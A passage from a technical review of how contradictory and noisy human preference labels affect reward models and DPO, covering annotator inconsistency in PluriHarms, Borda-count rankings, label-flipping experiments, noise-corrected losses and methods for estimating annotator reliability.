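The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which the researchers considered equivalent. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, they considered a question about the personal details a school records more harmful than one about how it records grades. In a separate analysis, they counted an annotator's ratings of one of these four pairs as consistent if the more harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher. (The main text gives a different rule, but only the appendix's rule fits the reported averages.) About 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were therefore answers that the researchers considered right.

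The three equivalent pairs give a fairer estimate. On these, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Differences above 30 points occurred in 5% of ratings for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for two requests to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The equivalence of the pairs is debatable, since a single researcher judged it and people rated the first reactor request 15 points higher on average. Many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

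Scores may also be less stable than comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators agreed more closely when they compared two items than when they scored each one. But the ChatGPT users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed some of their choices when they compared the same pairs again.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out annotators with high inconsistency changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, and shifts the average rating by 13 points. For this analysis, they did not use the matched pairs. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as child harm and privacy, and the researchers computed

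$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of that person's ratings chosen at random}}$$

An annotator whose ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes has a ratio of 1. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than the other half. If the halves are equal in size, removing either half shifts the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

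To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the consistent half of annotators, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The reported 18.6% matches the sum of the two, 28 of 150, but only the first 17 changes show what would happen if a developer filtered out inconsistent annotators.

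Even 11% would matter, because those verdicts could determine which requests an assistant refuses. It isn't clear, though, that the filter removes unreliable people. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates every prompt about children as highly harmful will have a low ratio for that theme, while someone who rates a question about school records differently from one about gaining a child's trust online will have a higher ratio. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic over people who judge each request, which could also explain why the "consistent" half gives higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering by this measure produces better reward models.

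They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency between annotators, so developers would have to test each annotator with repeated items rather than rely on recruiting a particular kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of items repeats, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

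### Combining datasets with different instructions

Developers often train a reward model on several datasets at once, and these may contradict each other even if each is consistent. The same problem occurs within HH-RLHF, where one part rewards helpfulness and the other harmlessness. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) notes that reward models trained for only one of these qualities do much worse than chance on the other, although a model trained on both can learn when each applies. The prompts probably help it learn this, since an ordinary request usually calls for help and an attempt to provoke the model usually calls for caution, but the parent's fever question could belong to either part.

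In other combinations, the prompts contain no such hint. Movva and colleagues compared seven datasets by looking for features that often distinguish the two responses in a pair. They converted each response into a vector, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on the differences. Their autoencoder described each difference using about four of 32 possible features. They then used a language model to put each feature into words and a regression to estimate how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

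The datasets differed most on refusals. On LMArena, a public website where users vote on answers from two models, a response that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. In HH-RLHF, a response was 14 points less likely to win if it went along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on LMArena and Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

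Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from LMArena and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where random guessing picks the right response 25% of the time. The model scored 8.9%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly set a refusal against an unsafe answer, and accuracy rose to 46.2% with no measurable loss on other skills. Many users presumably did want the unsafe answer, so the original labels weren't mistakes in the usual sense. The researchers reversed them because a developer also has to protect other people.

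Two datasets can show opposite preferences because their prompts differ, even if their annotators would agree about the same pair. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to score responses lower for mentioning sustainability, even when it is relevant to the question.

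MultiPref allows a direct test because both groups labelled the same pairs. Each pair had four annotators, two of them crowdworkers and two of them experts who had passed a screening. *Whose Gold?* reports large disagreement between the two groups on individual pairs, but the groups were also divided internally. Both groups were internally unanimous on only 2,885 of 10,461 pairs (27.6%). The remaining 72.4% is far more than the 39% that Zhang and colleagues counted as disputed, probably because they ignored cases with only ties and slight preferences.

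Opposite preferences are better documented than the effects of combining them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which selected preference pairs on a large scale, reports that in initial experiments such mixtures led reward models to rely on superficial cues like text format. One plausible reason is that opposite preferences about content cancel out in training, leaving a shared preference for headings and lists.

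### The limits of repeated labels

Repeated labels can separate lasting differences between people from momentary slips. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different annotators disagree about a pair, $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one annotator's two labels disagree, and τ measures how much annotators differ persistently. In the earlier example, where 20% of labels favour fever response C over B, two annotators disagree 32% of the time, whatever the cause. The gap is zero if all those labels are slips, because one person's two labels then disagree just as often, and the full 32 points if a fifth of people always prefer C.

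The calculation assumes that annotators judge the pair afresh the second time. Suppose all the labels for C are slips, but half the annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. Then $D_{\text{same}}$ falls to 16%, and the gap of 16 points looks like a lasting difference between people when there is none. For this reason, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats.

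Even a reliable gap doesn't explain why people differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites ambiguous wording, personal interpretation and differing values as possible reasons. Any of these, or a mistaken belief about C's dose, could lead an annotator to choose C every time the developers asked.

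## What a single score does with contradictory labels

Standard training fits one reward gap to each pair of responses, regardless of why annotators disagreed. With enough labels, the size of that gap depends only on how many labels favor each response.

### One pair with many labels

Suppose many annotators label the same two responses, and a share p of them prefer the first. Write g for the reward gap in favour of the first response. The average loss on this pair is

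$$\ell(g) = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g).$$

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − p. The loss therefore falls as long as the predicted preference σ(g) is below p, and rises once it is above. The minimum is where the two are equal:

$$g^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A vote of 7 to 3 gives a score gap of 0.85, 9 to 1 gives 2.20, and 5 to 5 gives zero. A vote of 700 to 300 also gives 0.85, so the gap doesn't show how many people voted. A gap of zero can mean that all the annotators find the two responses equally good, or that half consider one of them dangerous and the other half consider it the only useful answer.

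The loss doesn't reach zero even at the best gap between the two scores. For a vote of 7 to 3, it is 0.611, the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. The scores can reproduce the 70% preference rate, but they can't predict which response the next annotator will choose.

### A cycle ends in a tie

Now suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Taken alone, each pair calls for a gap of 0.85 and would have a loss of 0.611. But the three gaps, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), always add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.85. The loss curve is also strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere. The average of its values at three points is therefore at least its value at their average:

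$$\frac{\ell(g_1)+\ell(g_2)+\ell(g_3)}{3} \;\ge\; \ell\!\left(\frac{g_1+g_2+g_3}{3}\right) = \ell(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

The two sides are equal only if the three gaps are equal, and since the gaps add up to zero, each must be zero. Training therefore gives A, B and C the same score, and the loss stays at 0.693, the same as if the annotators had chosen at random. Training a policy on these scores does not push it to change how often it gives each answer.

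We can't tell from the scores alone whether annotators were indifferent or their preferences formed a cycle, but we can tell by comparing the loss with the entropy of the labels, provided each pair has many labels. The loss is 0.693 in both cases. If annotators were indifferent, the entropy is also 0.693, so no scores could achieve a lower loss. In the cycle here, the entropy is 0.611, and the remaining 0.082 of the loss comes from putting the three responses on one scale.

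### How a strong minority objection is lost

Suppose 60% of annotators favour C, the exact dose, over A, the refusal, by a gap of 2. The other 40% favour A by a gap of 4 because they fear an overdose. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so A is ahead by 0.4. But the dataset contains only choices. The first group chooses C 88% of the time and the second group 1.8% of the time, so the pooled share of labels for C is

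$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) = 0.528 + 0.007 \approx 0.54.$$

Training fits a gap of ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14, in favour of C. If both answers were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the exact dose about four times as often as the refusal.

A stronger objection would hardly change this. If the minority never chose C, C's share would still be 52.9%, and the gap would be 0.11. Someone who already picks A almost every time can't use more labels to show that they consider C even worse.

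The average gap may not be the right answer, because using it means assuming that a gap of 4 for one person matters twice as much as a gap of 2 for another, and comparisons can't show whether that's true. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations in which everyone values the first of two options at 0. In one population, half the people value the second option at 3 and half at −1, an average of 1. In the other, half value it at 1 and half at −3, an average of −1. Labels split evenly in both populations, so any method must return the same scores for both, and those scores are wrong for at least one.

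Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises applicants to US colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If developers train on those users' choices, the chatbot will mention the grant less, greatly harming the minority who need it. The researchers also warn that giving the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

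More informative labels can help with part of the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify the mix of preferences among annotators from pairwise labels alone and need rankings of at least three responses. But a ranking doesn't record how much worse the last response is than the one above it.

### Pooled training ranks by Borda count

When a prompt has more than two responses, each response's score depends on all the comparisons it takes part in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting order is the one given by the Borda count, an old voting rule. For n responses, the Borda count of y is its average chance of winning a comparison:

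$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

P(y ≻ z) is the share of labels that favour y over z, and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win. According to the theorem, y gets a higher score than z exactly when y has a higher Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a free choice of score for every response. A small penalty on large scores keeps the optimal scores finite, since the score of a response that won every comparison would otherwise increase without limit.

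For the proof without that penalty, consider the scores at which the loss is lowest. A small change to any one score can't reduce the loss further, and this is only possible if each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \mathrm{BC}(y)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher score always goes with a higher Borda count. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to the mathematician Zermelo and extend the theorem to pairs sampled unevenly by weighting each response's wins by how often its opponents appear.

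The result can overrule a majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, here applied to the fever responses, 60% of people value C at 10 and the rest at 0. Almost everyone values B at 3 (90%, with the rest at 1), and everyone values A at 2. C has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. Training nevertheless puts B first:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score (A set to 0) |
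|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, general guidance | 90% | – | 40% | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C, exact dose | 60% | 60% | – | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| A, refusal | – | 10% | 40% | 0.33 | 0 |

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability and ranks polarising responses lower. Critics object that it favours bland answers. For the parent, B may well be the best choice, since 40% of people consider C the worst. When A and C were the only responses, there was no compromise to rank first, so the majority's preference won.

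The winner also depends on which responses annotators see. With the percentages in the table, the weighted version of the theorem puts B above C only if more than a quarter of the sampled responses are refusals. B leads because it beats A so often, and that advantage counts for less when the sample contains fewer refusals. If the model generating the responses refuses only 20% of the time, the exact dose wins, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, because these models often produce many rewordings of one answer, and each rewording acts as an extra opponent.

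Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If a third of the people who prefer C falsely claim to prefer A to B, B's win rate against A drops from 90% to 70%, its Borda count falls to 0.53, and C comes first.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the percentages. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. C wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that training preserves pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This result is less reassuring if the "majority" on a pair is then just that evaluator's choice, since most people might disagree with it.

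Siththaranjan and colleagues show that scores learned from pooled labels still rank responses by average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. Random lapses of judgement may come close to meeting this condition, but fear of an overdose doesn't, because it affects people's judgements of C far more than those of A.

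### When each pair has one label

With limited data, training can depart from the Borda order. Most pairs in HH-RLHF have one label from one person, so p is either 1 or 0, and the formula for the best gap gives infinity. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. In practice, the gaps stay finite because developers stop training early or penalise large values, and because the network can't adjust each score separately.

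A large network can still memorise many labels, including wrong ones, but not two opposite labels on exactly the same pair, because it gives that pair only one score gap. If one annotator prefers B to C and another prefers a reworded C to a reworded B, the network can fit both labels, and the contradiction then doesn't raise the training loss. A training loss near zero is therefore poor evidence that the labels were consistent.

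*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes reward models whose performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. Cohere trained on about four million lower-quality samples in a single pass, then on about 350,000 better ones. It also gave its most trusted labels a target of 0.999 instead of 1, so the best gap between the two responses' scores is 6.9 rather than infinite. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly reached a loss near zero but learned surface patterns in the text.

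*What do Reward Models Memorize?* measures memorisation by comparing a reward model's predictions for a pair when the pair was in its training data and when it wasn't. The researchers trained a small reward model on each of 25 random subsets of PRISM, with each pair in 20 of them, and did the same for Community Alignment. The model memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, although the researchers had expected a good reward model to learn general rules for obvious pairs and memorise difficult ones. For PRISM, this is partly a result of the setup, since the training objective included the strength of each preference. But the researchers found the same pattern in Community Alignment, where training didn't use this information.

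The disputed pairs were an exception. In PRISM, predictions for pairs with opinionated answers to political questions tended to be middling whether or not the model had trained on them. Refusals were another exception. The models usually favoured compliant answers, and they learned to prefer a refusal mainly by memorising that pair. Adding labels that favour refusing dangerous requests may therefore correct a model's preferences on those prompts but not on similar ones. The evidence is limited because each pair was missing from only five subsets and the researchers measured associations rather than causes. However, a larger model led to the same conclusions.

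The network also shares its parameters between prompts, so labels can interfere without contradicting each other. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer an answer without a dose for the first parent, and 90% prefer one with a dose for the second parent, who supplies the child's weight and a dosing table. If the reward model can't tell the two situations apart, it has to use the same gap for both. With equal numbers of labels, that gap is zero. If prompts like the first parent's are three times as common, 70% of the pooled labels oppose stating a dose, and the gap is 0.85 against it. The model then gets the second parent's case wrong, although annotators largely agreed about it.

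*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem about reward models that score a response with a weighted sum of its features. Bradley-Terry training can make such a model rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, because the same weights also have to fit other comparisons. The theorem covers linear scores, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large networks that learn their own features.

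### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Researchers can test how contradictory labels affect a model by reversing some labels at random. This shifts the share of labels for each response in the same way as accidental labelling errors. Suppose 90% of labels favour B over C. Reversing 30% of them at random leaves 66% in favour of B, and the best gap between their scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. B stays ahead until half the labels are reversed, so the gaps should shrink long before the model starts scoring the wrong response higher.

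Experiments on language models mostly agree. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels in four datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted preference probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset, the predictions became better calibrated, which suggests that the original model was overconfident.

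Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong, but their figures don't quite support this. A model that guesses is right half the time, so if the best accuracy had been 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. The lowest result, 79% of the best accuracy for a seven-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, would then mean an accuracy of only 55%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, with 86 million and two billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but it disagreed with a model trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs. The smaller model's average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 33% were wrong. The smaller model also came to rely more on length,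 with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed.

The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, both models lost nearly all of what they had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to learning. If so, random reversals understate the problem, because real annotators are more likely to waver over close calls than over obvious pairs.

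To test how this affects a policy's answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and scored these selections with the model trained on the original labels. Responses selected by the model trained with half its labels reversed scored no better than random ones. That model's own top score still rose as the number of responses increased, but this would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. The original labels are also an imperfect standard, since participants in another part of Wu's study agreed with HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time.

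Studies also measure label noise in different ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones. A random choice between two responses is right half the time, so replacing half the labels reverses only about a quarter of them. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with half its labels replaced still scored 76% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and fell to 53% only when every label was random. Its accuracy on safety questions held up comparatively well. The paper used a loss designed for graded preferences, so plain Bradley-Terry training might respond differently.

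*The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, found much greater harm. It tested simulated control tasks instead of language models: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. A program compared short clips of behaviour using the task's true reward, and Páez Franco reversed its preferences with a probability of 0, 25, 40, 50, 75 or 100%. At 25%, final performance was already significantly worse in every setting except the pendulum task with clips selected by the algorithm's uncertainty.

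Páez Franco concludes that RLHF handles diverse human preferences poorly, but random reversals resemble careless clicking rather than the choices of people with stable, differing values. In theory, a moderate share of random reversals should shrink the rewards and leave the best behaviour largely unchanged, so the decline may have occurred because there were too few comparisons for the errors to average out. The thesis also measured what the trained policy did, while the language model studies mostly measured how often a reward model picked the right response. A reward model can keep most of its accuracy and still be worse for training a policy.

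These experiments reverse labels at random, which weakens every preference a little. None of them reproduces organised disagreement, such as a minority of annotators who always reject exact doses. Those annotators' labels affect one kind of response and don't cancel out across the dataset.

### DPO and one-off labels

DPO computes its scores from the policy's own probabilities, so an infinite gap translates directly into extreme probabilities. Setting the gap between two such scores equal to ln(p/(1−p)) gives

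$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and a 7 to 3 vote for B over C, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B against C by about 4,800. That is a large change for a disputed pair, but C remains possible. If the only label came from one of the seven who preferred B, p is 1 and the right side is infinite for every β, so the probability of C must go to zero. A larger β normally keeps the policy close to its starting point, but here it only slows the decline during training, and the probability of C still goes to zero.

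In ordinary RLHF, developers finish training the reward model before they train the policy. The gaps between the reward model's scores are finite by then, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit how far the policy follows them. In DPO, the same network has to fit the labels and stay close to the starting model, and only an infinite gap fully fits a comparison that was labelled just once.

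Even a finite gap can make the probabilities extreme. To predict a single label with 95% confidence, DPO needs a gap of about 3. With β = 0.1, this means multiplying the odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Making each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 300-token rejected response about 10% less likely is enough to do this.

Even the preferred response can become less likely. If B's probability halves and C's falls to a thousandth of its original value, the gap grows by 0.62 and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, which annotators may never have compared with B or C.

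These properties hold at the optimum, which a short training run won't reach. Still, DPO has proved sensitive to wrong labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), accuracy dropped as researchers reversed more labels, and it dropped fastest for DPO and SimPO, a related method that has no reference model. The experiment didn't measure how extreme the probabilities became, so it doesn't prove that unbounded gaps caused the drop.

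## Correcting, discarding and softening doubtful labels

Developers who doubt a label can reverse it, delete it, or keep it but give it less weight. To decide which labels are doubtful, they usually use other models, because few comparisons are labelled more than once.

### Preference strength by model vote

The researchers behind *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score in all ten models and took the average:

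$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y_w)-r_m(x,y_l)\big]$$

They call this the pair's preference strength. It was 9.16 for a request for a singer's home address, where the annotator had chosen the refusal, and 0.003 for two similar replies about a running routine. For a pair about studying for a test it was −5.86, so the models clearly favoured the response the annotator had rejected. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative strength.

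The models ranked these pairs opposite to their labels, even though they had trained on those labels. This can happen because a network shares its parameters between pairs, which lets many similar labels outweigh one that contradicts them. A negative strength therefore means a label doesn't fit the pattern in the rest of the dataset.

On a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest strength. The researchers then divided the training data into ten equal parts by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest parts improved the models trained on them.

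For their full training runs, the researchers either reversed the doubtful labels or softened them. They combined softening, and in one version reversal, with a margin, which requires a larger reward gap for pairs with a stronger preference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\hat\mu\big)$$

The paper's formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably what the researchers meant. Policies trained with the corrected reward models moved steadily away from their starting point, while the uncorrected model caused sudden, erratic changes late in training. GPT-4-turbo also judged the new policies' answers to harmful prompts much better. The improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

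The uncorrected reward model predicted the original human labels in the validation set better than the corrected models did, but the corrected models did better overall once GPT-4 had relabelled the set. The researchers conclude that the uncorrected model had overfitted to noise. But no model can predict random mistakes in labels it hasn't seen, so the uncorrected model must have learned something regular about how crowdworkers choose. That could be a bad habit, such as trusting a confident tone, or a sensible preference that GPT-4's labels don't reflect. The ten models can't be used to tell which it is, because they were all trained on the same labels.

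### Softened labels and noise-corrected losses

Write ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) for the ordinary loss on a label, where g is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response. Label smoothing mixes in a small share α of the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(g) + \alpha\,\ell(-g)$$

Even for a pair with only one label, the smoothed loss is lowest at a finite gap of ln((1−α)/α), which is 2.20 for α = 0.1.

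Smoothing prevents overconfidence but doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that does, provided that every label has the same known chance e of being wrong and that e is below one half:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(g) - e\,\ell(-g)}{1-2e}$$

To see why it works, let g now be the gap in favour of the response that deserves the label. A wrong label swaps g and −g. The average of the numerator over right and wrong labels is

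$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)\,\ell(g)-e\,\ell(-g)\big] + e\big[(1-e)\,\ell(-g)-e\,\ell(g)\big] = (1-2e)\,\ell(g)$$

Dividing by 1−2e leaves ℓ(g), the loss on the correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues developed this formula for DPO, but it also works for reward models.

In the earlier example, reversing 30% of the labels at random cuts B's share against C from 90% to 66%, and the best gap from 2.20 to 0.66.

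| Loss | Best gap with 66% of labels for B | Best gap with a single label for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | Infinite |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Noise-corrected, e = 0.3 | 2.20 | Infinite |

Labelling mistakes shrink the gap between scores. Smoothing shrinks it further, while the noise-corrected loss restores it. But the correction can make the gap harder to control for pairs with a single label. The ordinary loss has almost no gradient once the gap is large, whereas the corrected loss keeps widening the gap with a gradient of at least e/(1−2e), or 0.75 here, however large the gap becomes. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on how much this loss can vary assumes that scores are bounded, but a large network's scores may not be.

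The correction also needs more data. In their theorem, the bound on the error grows with 1/(1−2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the bound constant therefore takes about six times as many labels as noiseless data would when e is 0.3, and 25 times as many when it is 0.4. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The researchers found the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, although the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that the noise would need more comparisons to average out.

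Nobody knows e in practice, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. But mistakes and real disagreement look the same in pooled labels. If 34% of people really prefer the exact dose and nobody makes a mistake, a correction with e = 0.3 still raises the reward model's gap from 0.66 to 2.20, as if only 10% preferred it.

### Errors that depend on the content

Random mistakes at a rate e below one half shrink the gap between two responses but leave the same one ahead. The order also survives when there are more than two responses. If a share p of people prefer one response to another, the share of labels in its favour is

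$$\tilde p = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

Every share moves towards one half by the same factor, and so does every Borda count, so the responses keep their order.

The results of *PaTaRM* (2025) fit this calculation. With 10–20% of labels reversed, a Bradley-Terry reward model's best score on RewardBench fell steadily, and at 50% the model did no better than chance. The paper's own method, which judges responses against written rubrics, held up much better. At 50%, however, it can't have learned people's preferences from the labels, so its advantage presumably came from the underlying language model and the rubrics.

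The error rate can vary between labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows for annotators who make more mistakes when the better response is in one position. Suppose they err 10% of the time when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second. If each position has the better response half the time, the effect on the loss is the same as a 20% error rate for every label. This covers annotators who tend to click the left-hand response, but not those who tend to overlook dangerous doses.

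Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer B to C if they read both carefully, but half of those 90% don't notice that C ignores the child's weight, and choose C. Only 45% of the labels then favour B. If such pairs make up 2% of the dataset and the error rate elsewhere is 5%, the overall error rate is 5.8%. The ordinary loss gives C a lead of 0.20. The corrected loss with e = 0.058 increases the lead to 0.23, even though e matches the overall error rate.

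*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure. The researchers reversed labels in HH-RLHF, either at random or depending on response length, and then trained a language model on the data. Dr.DPO, a method that explicitly models label noise, performed worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels had length-dependent errors. Wu argues that real annotators' errors are also structured, because wording, framing and the way a question is put influence what people choose.

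### Votes and annotator reliability

If several people label each pair, a majority vote can remove many mistakes. When each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three annotators is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. But a majority vote treats a 3 to 2 split the same as a 5 to 0 one, and it gives careless annotators as much influence as careful ones.

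Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, try to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Their method, RGPO, assumes that every pair has a true preference, which can be a tie, and that each annotator has a fixed chance of giving each label when a given preference is true. It estimates both by repeating two steps:

1. Use the current estimates of the annotators' reliability to calculate how likely each possible true preference is for every pair.
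2. Use these probabilities to recalculate how often each annotator gives the right label and how often each wrong one.

When there are only two possible labels and neither is more likely beforehand, the vote of an annotator who is right with probability a has a weight of ln(a/(1−a)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and can therefore outvote two who are each right 70% of the time, whose combined weight is 1.69.

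RGPO also gives a pair more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on it. Huang and colleagues tested the method on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. With DPO on MultiPref, it raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Part of the improvement may have come from discarding pairs. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for an ordinary vote, and left them out of training. Simply removing the pairs on which annotators were least confident raised Llama's win rate to 45.2%. Results on HelpSteer2 also improved in most tests, but that dataset doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list instead. A position may not correspond to one person, so the gain isn't clear evidence that RGPO identified the reliable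 annotators.

RGPO gives each pair at least half weight to avoid discounting disputed pairs too heavily. When weights could fall to zero, Llama's length-adjusted win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, was 35.5%, no better than with ordinary DPO. It was 37.5% without consensus weights and 38.3% with RGPO's usual ones.

Reliability here mostly means agreement with other annotators. Suppose eight of ten annotators always prefer the exact dose and two always object. RGPO would probably treat the majority's choice as the true preference and give the objectors' labels less weight on other pairs too. If the objectors' estimated accuracy fell below 50%, the weight in the two-label example would become negative, and their objection would count in favour of the dose. Huang and colleagues describe the "true preference" as a statistical summary and don't claim it is the only right answer. Since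 they used only helpfulness labels, their results don't show what RGPO does to safety objections.

### Removing cycles

Liu and colleagues use the cycle test to measure how often a judge model contradicts itself. Their Conflict Detection Rate is the share of prompts where the judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle. They tested several judge models on prompts from RewardBench 2, each with four responses and therefore six comparisons. The average rate was 4.9%, and Qwen3-32B had the highest at 6.7%.

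A judge that declares more ties will usually produce fewer cycles, so a low conflict rate doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is good. Two of the researchers' prompts for Qwen3-32B listed the same criteria but gave different instructions about ties. The prompt that encouraged a clear winner led to a conflict rate of 5.7% and an accuracy of 82.0%, while the one that asked for a tie in case of doubt led to 2.3% and 76.8%. Some of the loss in accuracy is automatic, because this test counts a tie as a wrong answer.

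Their method for repairing the verdicts, Deconflicted Graph Rewards (DGR), works during reinforcement learning and doesn't need a separate reward model:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser.
2. A program looks for the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. For up to ten responses, it can find this set by trying all the possibilities. For more, it can use an approximation.
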